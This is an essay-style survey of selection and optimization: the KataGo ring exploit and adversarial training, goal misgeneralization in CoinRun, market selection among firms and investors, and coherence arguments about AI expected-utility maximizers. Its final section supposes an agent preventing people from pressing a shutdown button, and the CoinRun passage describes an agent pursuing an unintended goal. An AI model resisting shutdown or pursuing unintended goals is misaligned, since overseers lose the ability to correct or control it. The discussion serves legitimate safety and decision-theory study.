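In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions that it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for anyone to add examples of them all.

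### Why average performance hides such gaps

Rare positions in Go, like rare questions to a language model, have little effect on the average loss. If rings of stones decide one self-play game in 100,000, learning to handle them perfectly would raise the win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. An adversary that creates a ring in every game can use the same weakness to win nearly every time.

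Self-play did not prevent this weakness in KataGo, although idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo plays against a copy with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to steer the game towards them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is a main cause of the weakness but have not shown it directly.

Wu's explanation is that the network relies on rules that nearly always work. In Go, a group is safe if it has two "eyes", empty points inside it that the opponent cannot fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But this rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, and such groups are rare in self-play. Wu notes that the exception also surprises people, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

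Adversarial training changes which situations count. Ideally, it would choose the parameters θ to achieve

min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a),

where L(θ, a) is the program's loss against opponent a. This means making the program as good as possible against whichever opponent is worst for it. Since nobody can search all possible opponents, engineers train against the ones they have found. Tseng and colleagues found it cheap to defend against any fixed attack, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest looking for cheaper ways to generate attacks, or training against many different opponents instead of a single copy.

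The same thing happened with a network that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point. The training also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

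### Goal misgeneralization

KataGo loses to the ring attack because it misjudges the position. A trained system can also fail in a new situation by keeping its skills but using them for a purpose its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, missing the coin.

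In the training levels, an agent that sought the coin and an agent that sought the right-hand end would have earned exactly the same reward. More training on those levels could not have told the two apart, even if it had continued until the score was perfect. A low loss therefore shows that a system behaves well in the situations it trained on, but not that it pursues the training objective as a goal. (Contraception exposes a similar gap between human desires and reproduction.)

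Varying the coin's position reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was in new levels. This fix was easy because the researchers knew which two things had always occurred together. A more complicated task may have many such pairs that nobody has noticed.

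*CoinRun* (2023) kept the coin at the right-hand end during training, then let an agent continue to learn in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without giving it any reward information there. The agent learned to pursue the coin when it used a method designed for such ambiguous goals. The paper also warns that an ordinary agent may collect more coins than expected because it is good at avoiding monsters and lava. Counting coins is therefore not enough to establish which goal an agent has learned.

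## Market competition among firms and traders

In a market, success is measured in money, and whoever gains money has more to invest next time. Economists have long argued that this process leaves markets to the firms and investors that make near-optimal decisions. Exact theorems about investors and good measurements of firms both show that the argument needs conditions that real markets often lack.

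### The "as if" argument

Economic models usually assume that firms maximize profit. Critics objected that managers lack the information and tools for the necessary calculations. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman replied that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the relevant formulas, although no player works them out. Similarly, he argued, firms behave as if they maximized expected profit, whether their managers decide by calculation, habit or chance, because firms that don't will lose resources and eventually close.

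Three years earlier, Alchian (1950) had made a weaker claim in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Firms need positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, so a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. If all the runners in a race loaf, the fastest still wins. Economists can nevertheless predict which kinds of firm will prosper. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, everyone still travelling later will be on that road. The prediction fails if nobody happened to take it.

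Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and in each, one player has been ahead the whole time by luck alone. How much a supermarket chain's forty-year survival suggests skill therefore depends partly on how many chains there were at the start.

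### What successful firms have to pass on

The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim with simple models in a dissertation finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. One concerns inheritance, since competition can spread a good way of making decisions only if the firms that profit from it keep using it as they grow.

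Suppose that half the capital in an industry belongs to firms that set good prices and earn 10% a year, while the other half earns nothing. All firms reinvest their profits. After one year, the well-run firms own 52% of the capital, and if they keep their pricing methods, they own 87% after 20 years. But if every firm chooses a new pricing method at random each year, only about half the capital is well managed, however long competition continues. In the Price equation, the covariance between good pricing and growth is positive, but failures of transmission cancel it.

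Firms have routines to pass on. Winter (1968), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, describes a firm partly by its existing patterns of routine activity, which can last for years. Alchian thought that imitation played the role of heredity, since firms copy whatever successful rivals have in common.

Maximizing profit can shorten a firm's life. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms with uncertain earnings that go bankrupt when their capital runs out. They proved that a firm is almost certain to fail eventually if it maximizes the expected value of its payments to investors, with later payments counting for less. A dollar kept in the business protects it against future losses, but this protection is worth less when the firm already has plenty of capital. Above some level of capital, investors therefore do best if the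 firm pays out all further profits. Its capital never grows beyond that level, and eventually a run of losses uses it up.

Suppose a firm gains one unit of capital in 60% of years, loses one in the rest, and pays out everything above five units. If it starts with five, it fails after about 74 years on average. A firm that started with the same capital but kept all its profits would have an 87% chance of never failing. Investors would have little reason to finance a firm that never paid them. But Dutta and Radner show that a firm can have a chance of surviving forever if it pays out at a steady rate below its average earnings. Such firms can attract investment when the market rate of return is below what the best firms could offer. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms that survive to old age will be ones that did not maximize profit.

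The model leaves out takeovers, which might remove managers who keep too much money in the business. Failure can also take a very long time. If the firm in the example let its reserve reach ten units, it would last about 800 years on average. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that only profit maximizers survive, but does not show that maximizers fail quickly enough to be rare.

Even when profit maximizers take over, the economy may remain inefficient. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) examined firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable conditions, the firms that maximize profit drive out the rest. But growing firms produce more, which changes prices and therefore which firms are most profitable. In some examples, capital keeps shifting between firms in cycles, and production never settles at the efficient level.

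### How betting redistributes wealth

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) works out in full a simpler case, in which investors bet against each other. In each round, one security pays out if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. All investors save the same share of their wealth and have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption always adds the same amount of utility. Each investor therefore divides their savings between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails.

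Let ρ be the true probability of heads, ρᵢ the probability that investor i believes in, and q the price of the heads security, with 1 − q the price of the other. Heads multiplies the investor's savings by ρᵢ/q, and tails multiplies them by (1 − ρᵢ)/(1 − q). Everyone pays the same prices, so these cancel when we compare two investors. The ratio of investor 1's wealth to investor 2's is multiplied by ρ₁/ρ₂ after heads and by (1 − ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₂) after tails. The logarithm of this ratio therefore grows on average by

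ρ ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₂)] = D₂ − D₁

per bet, where

Dᵢ = ρ ln(ρ/ρᵢ) + (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρᵢ)].

Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of investor i's belief from the truth. It is zero if the belief is correct and positive otherwise, so wealth moves towards the investor whose belief is closer to the truth by this measure.

Suppose a coin is fair, and one investor knows this while a rival believes that the probability of heads is 0.52. The rival's divergence is 0.0008. The two start with equal wealth, and for the rival's share to fall from half to a quarter, the informed investor must become three times as rich as the rival. This takes about ln 3/0.0008, or 1,400 bets, and after that many bets there is still a 23% chance that the rival has been lucky and is the richer of the two. If the rival believed the probability was 0.60, the same fall would take only about 54 bets,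 because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error.

Dividing wealth in proportion to the true probabilities is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. It maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, which is very different from maximizing expected wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money. Someone who stakes everything on heads each time raises their expected wealth by 20% per round, but has only a one-in-27,000 chance of having any money left after 20 rounds. The Kelly rule puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, which has the same effect as betting 20% on heads and keeping the rest. Wealth then typically grows by about 2% per round.

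The price of the heads security is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Each investor's share of the wealth changes exactly as the probability of a hypothesis changes under Bayes' rule, so the price changes like the prediction of a Bayesian whose hypotheses are the investors' beliefs. In the long run, the price cannot become more accurate than the most accurate investor's belief.

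A market price can become less accurate than it was at the start. Suppose investors bet on a fair coin, and two equally rich investors put the probability of heads at 0.46 and 0.55. Their errors nearly cancel, so the price of a bet that pays 1 on heads starts at 0.505. But 0.46 is closer to the truth, so that investor gradually wins all the money and the price moves to 0.46. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that in the standard models, selecting the most accurate investor removes the benefit of averaging opposite biases. If the beliefs were 0.45 and 0.55, neither investor would disappear, and the price would keep swinging between the two.

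### When correct beliefs win

Investors with correct beliefs can still lose if they are too cautious. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone has the same savings rule, investors who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next round end up with all the wealth (recounted in Sandroni 2000, *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*). If no investor does this, the winners need not be those who predict best.

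Two investors make even-money bets on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The first knows the true probability but is twice as averse to risk as a Kelly bettor, and splits their money 55% on heads and 45% on tails. The second has logarithmic utility but wrongly believes the probability of heads is 57%, and so puts 57% on heads. This is closer to the growth-optimal 60%, so after 1,000 bets the second investor is typically about 23 times as rich as the first, if both save at the same rate. Both maximize expected utility given their own beliefs. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), some rational strategies can even lose to strategies that no rational investor would use.

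Sandroni, and Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then let investors choose how much to save. They found that in a complete market, where people can trade claims on every possible event, attitudes to risk no longer decide who survives if total consumption stays within fixed limits. If investors are also equally patient, those with correct beliefs eventually drive out those whose beliefs stay wrong.

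In such a market, investors 1 and 2 trade until

u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = k × P₁/P₂.

Here c is an investor's consumption, u′ is how much they would value a little more of it, P is the probability they originally gave to everything that has happened so far, and k is a constant. The equation holds because each investor trades consumption in futures they think unlikely for more in futures they think likely. If investor 1 is right and investor 2 remains wrong, P₁/P₂ grows without limit. Since total consumption is limited, u₁′ cannot fall to zero, so u₂′ must grow without limit, which happens only if investor 2's consumption shrinks towards zero.

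A more patient investor can outcompete one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose the investor who knows that the coin is fair consumes 5% of their wealth each round, while the rival who believes the probability is 0.52 consumes 4.9%. The rival's extra saving adds about 0.0011 per round to the logarithm of their relative wealth, while their mistaken belief subtracts only 0.0008. The rival eventually owns almost all the wealth, and the price settles at 0.52.

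Selection also favours investors who have less to learn. Suppose two equally patient investors both learn the truth from experience, but the first has to estimate one unknown quantity and the second has to estimate three. By Blume and Easley's formula, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's eventually grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The investor with the simpler model drives out the other, even though both end up with nearly correct beliefs.

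When markets are incomplete, an investor with mistaken beliefs can end up with most of the wealth, because other investors may have no way to bet against the mistake. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors can buy only a single asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, while the other expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the first saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the second saves three-eighths. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half each period relative to the other investor's. If they start out equal, the investor with correct beliefs has only 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine periods. A security that paid out only if the asset did badly would let the accurate investor profit from the optimist's mistake. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived.

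### Mistaken traders who survive or move prices

In 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that "noise traders", who act on mistaken beliefs, can do well by taking more risk. In the first paper, they showed that such traders can influence prices and earn higher expected returns than rational traders. But they assumed a fixed number of noise traders, so they could not show whether such traders would survive. In the second, they argued that each noise trader will probably fail, but a lucky few will become so rich that the group's share of wealth still grows.

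Blume and Easley object that this conclusion depends on assuming infinitely many traders. If a million people stake everything on the 60% coin in every round, only about 37 of them have any money after 20 rounds, but each of those has about a million times what they started with. The group's average wealth is then 38 times its starting level, compared with about 2.2 times for people who follow the Kelly rule. After 40 rounds, there is only about one chance in 750 that anybody in the group has money left. With infinitely many people, some would always have money left, and the average would keep rising.

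The objection is right about the long run, but how long that takes depends on the number of traders. For the first 20 rounds, the reckless group is ahead. A second objection seems stronger. The 1991 paper took prices as given, but in a real market noise traders would push up the price of whatever they overvalue, and other traders could profit from the mispricing.

Economic growth creates another exception. Suppose total consumption grows by 0.1% per round and the investor who knows the coin is fair is twice as averse to risk as the rival who believes the probability is 0.52. By Blume and Easley's formula for growing economies, the rival wins. The main reason is saving rather than risk. The accurate investor expects to be richer later and dislikes uneven consumption, so they save less now. Kogan, Ross and colleagues proved that markets select for accurate forecasts if either total endowments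 or relative risk aversion stays within limits, but that the result can't be extended much further. The same team had shown in 2006 that mistaken traders can continue to affect prices even when their share of the wealth becomes negligible, because they may bet heavily on extreme outcomes.

Where selection does work, it is slow. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility disagree about a stock market whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One knows the true average return and the other overestimates it by two points. The logarithm of their wealth ratio then grows by ½ × (2/20)², or 0.005 per year, so the mistaken investor takes about 220 years to fall from half of their combined wealth to a quarter. Using a more general model, Hongjun Yan found in 2008 that selection typically needed hundreds of years to have much effect. Investors retire and die much sooner,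 and new ones bring new mistakes. So if the stock market is hard to beat, the main reason is probably that well-informed investors trade large sums against visible errors, rather than that less-informed investors have lost their money.

### Productivity gaps between firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove badly run ones. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow reported even larger gaps in China and India, where the ratio was more than five to one. They estimated that allocating capital and labour among plants as efficiently as in the United States would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China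 and 40–60% in India.

These gaps come partly from errors in the data and from differences in prices and quality. A firm can also be profitable without being productive. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the two in industries with nearly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar. They found that selection acts on profit, so a plant with strong demand can survive even if it produces inefficiently. For example, a concrete plant with no rival nearby can charge enough to cover the cost of its inefficiency.

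### Management advice in Indian textile plants

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested directly whether firms were missing profitable improvements. They studied large textile firms near Mumbai, where many plants kept poor records of defects, repaired machines only after they broke down, and did not know what yarn they had in stock. The team chose 14 plants at random to receive five months of free help from a consulting firm. Another six received only a one-month diagnosis, so the researchers could collect comparable data.

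Productivity in the plants that received the full advice rose by 17% in the first year, according to results published in 2013. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this increased profits by about $300,000 per plant per year. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had also opened more plants. The experiment covered only 17 firms, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the basic improvements were clearly available, and the firms had left them unused for years.

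The evolutionary optimality challenge is to explain why competition had not already led the firms to adopt these management practices. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was information. Owners had never heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable. Competition did little to correct this. Tariffs protected the firms from foreign rivals, and new firms had difficulty raising money. Owners also trusted few people outside the family to run a plant, so a firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well it was managed. A better-run firm therefore could not easily expand and take its rivals' customers.

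About nine years after the experiment, the researchers found that the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. The plants were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants, and the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms. Winter's argument requires this kind of inheritance, though here it was imperfect.

### Whether competition narrows the gaps

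Ready-mixed concrete is useful for studying competition because it hardens too quickly to travel far, so each town is almost a separate market. In 2004, Syverson found that American concrete plants in denser markets were more productive on average and varied less in productivity. Competition could explain this either by driving out the worst plants or by making managers work harder.

Matthew Backus compared these explanations in 2020 and found no evidence that inefficient plants were more likely to close in competitive markets, or that customers there switched more readily to efficient ones. Instead, individual plants seemed to become more productive when they faced more competition. Competition therefore improved the industry, but apparently not through the selection that the "as if" argument describes. Firms can only respond to competition this way if they know what to change, and the Indian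 owners often didn't know.

Selection among American firms also seems to have weakened. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda reported in 2020 that businesses had become less likely to hire when their productivity rose or to shrink when it fell. They also found that productivity changes had varied more between businesses since the 1980s, which should have given competition more variation to act on.

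## The argument that optimized agents become coherent expected-utility maximizers

Firms can keep money-losing habits for decades, even under competition. Some researchers nevertheless expect powerful AI agents to lose any such habit that people could identify in advance, and so come to look like expected-utility maximizers with one fixed scale of value. Their argument starts from a theorem about preferences.

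### The axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit such a scale. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, the agent is indifferent.
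2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the probability leads to the same lottery Z in both cases.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

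An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. To find u, suppose that a traveller's best outcome is a week in Rome, with a value of 1, and the worst is a week at home, with a value of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a week in Paris and a 70% chance of Rome, Paris has a value of 0.7. Continuity ensures that such a probability exists, and independence lets us replace Paris with this gamble in any other lottery.

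The theorem does not show that breaking the axioms leads to losses. The usual argument for that relies on money pumps, series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it worse off by its own preferences. In an example on Arbital, your preferences violate transitivity because you prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. You will pay $50 for a taxi to the place you prefer, so if you start in Berkeley, three rides cost you $150 and take you back there.

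A passenger who looked ahead might refuse the first ride. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* therefore describes a series of offers that also exploits agents who reason backwards from the last choice. Unlike earlier versions of the argument, this one does not have to assume that such an agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice.

Another money pump on Arbital uses a simplified version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires u($1 million) to be more than 0.9 times u($5 million), and the second requires it to be less. Each option in the second pair is a 10% chance of the matching option in the first, so someone who makes both choices violates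 independence.

Suppose a switch determines which of the two long shots you will get, and it starts at the 10% chance of $1 million. You pay a cent to flip it. A ten-sided die then determines whether you can still win. Nine times in ten you win nothing, and you have wasted a cent. Otherwise you face the first pair of options, so you pay another cent to flip the switch back. Either way, you would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

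### Yudkowsky's premises and conclusion

Yudkowsky's argument has three main premises:

1. Incoherence costs something. An agent that doesn't fit any consistent probabilities and utilities will sometimes behave like the taxi passenger.
2. Strong and general optimization removes a visible loss if avoiding it is cheap. This requires no theory of rationality, because a developer, a training process or the agent itself only has to register that $150 has gone.
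3. Agents powerful enough to matter will have undergone such optimization.

Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two independent reasons for the third premise. The practical ways of building a powerful agent involve a lot of optimization, and an agent that hasn't been optimized enough would probably optimize itself. Yudkowsky gave this premise a 75% probability.

The conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should not expect to predict any specific incoherence in such an agent's behaviour. This is much weaker than claiming that the agent is globally optimal or even fully coherent. Perfect coherence would take too much computation. For example, an agent might say that a difficult theorem has a 30% chance of being true, but when asked about the theorem and a certain lemma together, say there is a 40% chance that both are true, because the lemma suggests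 a proof. Two statements together cannot be more probable than either one alone, so a person who sees both answers can spot the error. Yudkowsky claims only that people will not be able to predict large errors like this beforehand, because the agent can also do any computation that people could use to predict them, and would then correct them.

The agent is efficient relative to human observers, in the sense used for share prices and chess moves. Like the evolutionary optimality challenge, the argument considers one flaw at a time. If somebody predicts that an advanced AI will keep paying for circular taxi rides, Yudkowsky can ask why optimization would not have eliminated such an obvious loss.

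Yudkowsky lists several loopholes in the argument. Some incoherences may do no damage, so nothing would remove them. One kind of optimization might produce a very capable agent but leave a particular incoherence in place, which the agent might then tolerate in itself. There are so many possible minds that some highly optimized ones are probably exceptions. Some unknown method might be better than probability theory and expected utility. Developers might make a powerful agent by running known algorithms on enormous computers, then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Finally, even if we cannot predict any specific incoherence, it might be a mistake to reason about the agent as if it were coherent. Arbital therefore advises developers not to let the safety of an AI depend on its becoming coherent.

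### Whether coherence rules anything out

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that just twitches on the ground, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. The taxi passenger also maximizes a utility function if they prefer to be in San Francisco at noon, San Jose at one o'clock and Berkeley at two. If every behaviour counts as expected-utility maximization, we can't infer anything about how dangerous an agent is from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

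In 2019, Richard Ngo examined what coherence could mean for an agent that acts over time. The axioms describe preferences between hypothetical lotteries at a single moment, but an observer sees only one sequence of actions. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, the taxi loop is incoherent. But this definition also excludes some sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because success can't be judged from any single moment. If outcomes are entire histories, the book goal makes sense, but so does the taxi loop, since the passenger may like histories that contain round trips. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour. He preferred to ask whether an agent is "goal-directed" in the everyday sense, although people may disagree about which agents are.

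Wei Dai proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to distinguish them. Nobody who trains robots cares about the exact pattern of a robot's twitches, so the twitching robot no longer counts as maximizing utility by producing that pattern. This makes the argument meaningful again, but the definition of an outcome now depends on what people and training methods reward, which the axioms don't specify. Shah had already made a similar point, having acknowledged that people would never build the twitching robot but noted that this is a fact about people.

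Grace (2021) gives a different reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that incoherence can make some behaviour less likely without ruling it out, and that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences as well as its actions. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

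In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change this policy, which wastes $52 a year, even though an outsider could say that the assistant wanted this sequence of purchases.

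Grace expects an agent that corrects itself to end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to prefer some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively. This seems a good answer to Shah's objection, but it requires internal preferences that are distinct from behaviour, and some AI systems may have none. Grace also does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

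### Options that an agent cannot compare

The best-developed dispute concerns completeness. Suppose you can have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you have no preference between them. You might be indifferent, or you might be unable to compare them. Adding a $1 fee to the egg tests which is true. If you were indifferent, you would now prefer the album. If you still have no preference, there is a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

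No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and B would be equal, and so would B and A−. Then A and A− would also be equal, but you prefer A, the egg without the fee.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life and that standard decision theory offers no guidance to people who have them. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that incomplete preferences are irrational.

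However, they can leave you worse off. Suppose you own A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A−, and you don't object to either trade. If you toss a coin to decide on each trade, you have a one-in-four chance of ending up with A−, although you could have kept A.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that this pump doesn't force you to lose anything. You can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you turned down earlier. After trading A for B, you would then refuse A−, so you would end up with A or B, each half the time. Your preferences would still be incomplete. The policy never requires you to choose an option you like less, provided your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers and your own later choices.

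Thornley also checked the theorems that people cite for the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss. None of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms and does not mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern only the agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem connects avoidable losses to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

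The most thorough attempt to fill the gap is *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that rationality requires all four axioms. To defend completeness, he strengthens the pump above by assuming that a rational agent avoids situations where it has nothing to gain and might later choose something worse. An agent that trusts itself to follow Thornley's policy has little reason to accept this assumption. Rejecting it would also undermine Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms, because they assume that preferences are complete.

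Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of an AI that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to eliminate any risk of this outcome, whether 10%, 0.01% or smaller. This violates continuity, but the AI gets something it wants for each penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

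### A choice rule that avoids the losses

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned Thornley's policy into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which extends a rule of Bradley's to series of choices. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and rules out any that was worse than a plan that was available and acceptable earlier. It may pick any of the rest. In the example, the agent may keep A, or trade it for B and stop. It may not trade twice, because it would end up with A− when it could have kept A.

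Petersen proved that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extended the result to choices with uncertain consequences. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one. The owner of the egg meets this condition, but the taxi passenger does not.

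The result undermines the general claim that avoiding exploitation requires a utility function. It does not show that training would produce an agent with this rule, or that an agent would keep its gaps if it could easily remove them.

### Subagents that make a deal

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth described agents with incomplete preferences as committees. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if all members agree. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members would do better by making a deal that turns the committee into a single utility maximizer.

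In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, they can trade it for anchovy, but John vetoes the trade. If they start with anchovy, they can trade it for pepperoni, but David vetoes the trade. They therefore keep what they have, and the average value is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both gave up their vetoes, they would end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages would rise to 2 and 2.5. They would still get anchovy half the time, but the other half they would get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

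If the trades were not equally likely, the deal might favour one member. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having each member give up the veto with a probability chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. After such deals, the committee has a complete ranking. They concede that the argument assumes the members agree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied that the committee loses out only because it judges each trade separately. It could follow the "Caprice Rule", which forbids a plan if another available plan is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. In the example, this forbids refusing both trades, since accepting both is better for John and David. But it permits accepting only the first trade, so that they always eat anchovy, with average values of 1 and 3. The committee can therefore avoid the loss by planning, without settling on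 one ranking.

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers will come. Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities, and that if an agent doesn't suspect a better offer might follow, missing it won't give the agent a reason to change its preferences. Thornley seems right about this, but a far-sighted designer could still give a short-sighted agent complete preferences because such preferences perform better. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or SGD might do the same.

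Even then, completing the preferences does not always help. Suppose that half the time an agent can either take A, or take B and then exchange it for a better version of A. The other half of the time, A and B are swapped. An agent that always chooses A misses the better A in the first case, and one that always chooses B misses the better B in the second. Each policy therefore fails half the time, as does tossing a coin.

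### Why the dispute matters for shutdown

Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI agents that let people turn them off. An agent that prefers to stay on may resist shutdown, while one that prefers to be off may try to cause it. An agent with complete preferences is neutral between the two only if it values them exactly equally, so any small change to either breaks the tie. An agent with a preferential gap between them would stay neutral after small changes. In 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time.

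Wentworth objects that once an agent with Petersen's rule has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. It might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have gone the other way.

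In the pizza example, accepting both trades maximizes the simple average of John's and David's values, and always eating anchovy maximizes an average that gives David much more weight. Someone who watches the committee carry out either plan could therefore mistake it for a utility maximizer. The difference would be visible only if the committee started over repeatedly, and reliably chose pepperoni over mushroom but chose at random between anchovy and each of the others. For shutdown, though, people care about what the agent does after choosing its plan, so Wentworth's worry remains.

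Unforeseen options can also make the agent act as if it had filled some of its gaps. Petersen proved a limit to this in cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into five groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups. However many unforeseen options it meets, its choice will always be arbitrary between at least five options, including the best in each group.

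### Training, self-correction and competition

Grace distinguishes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could lead to more coherent agents. The process that makes the agent could remove the incoherence, the agent could correct itself, or more coherent rivals could replace it. Each depends on different premises.

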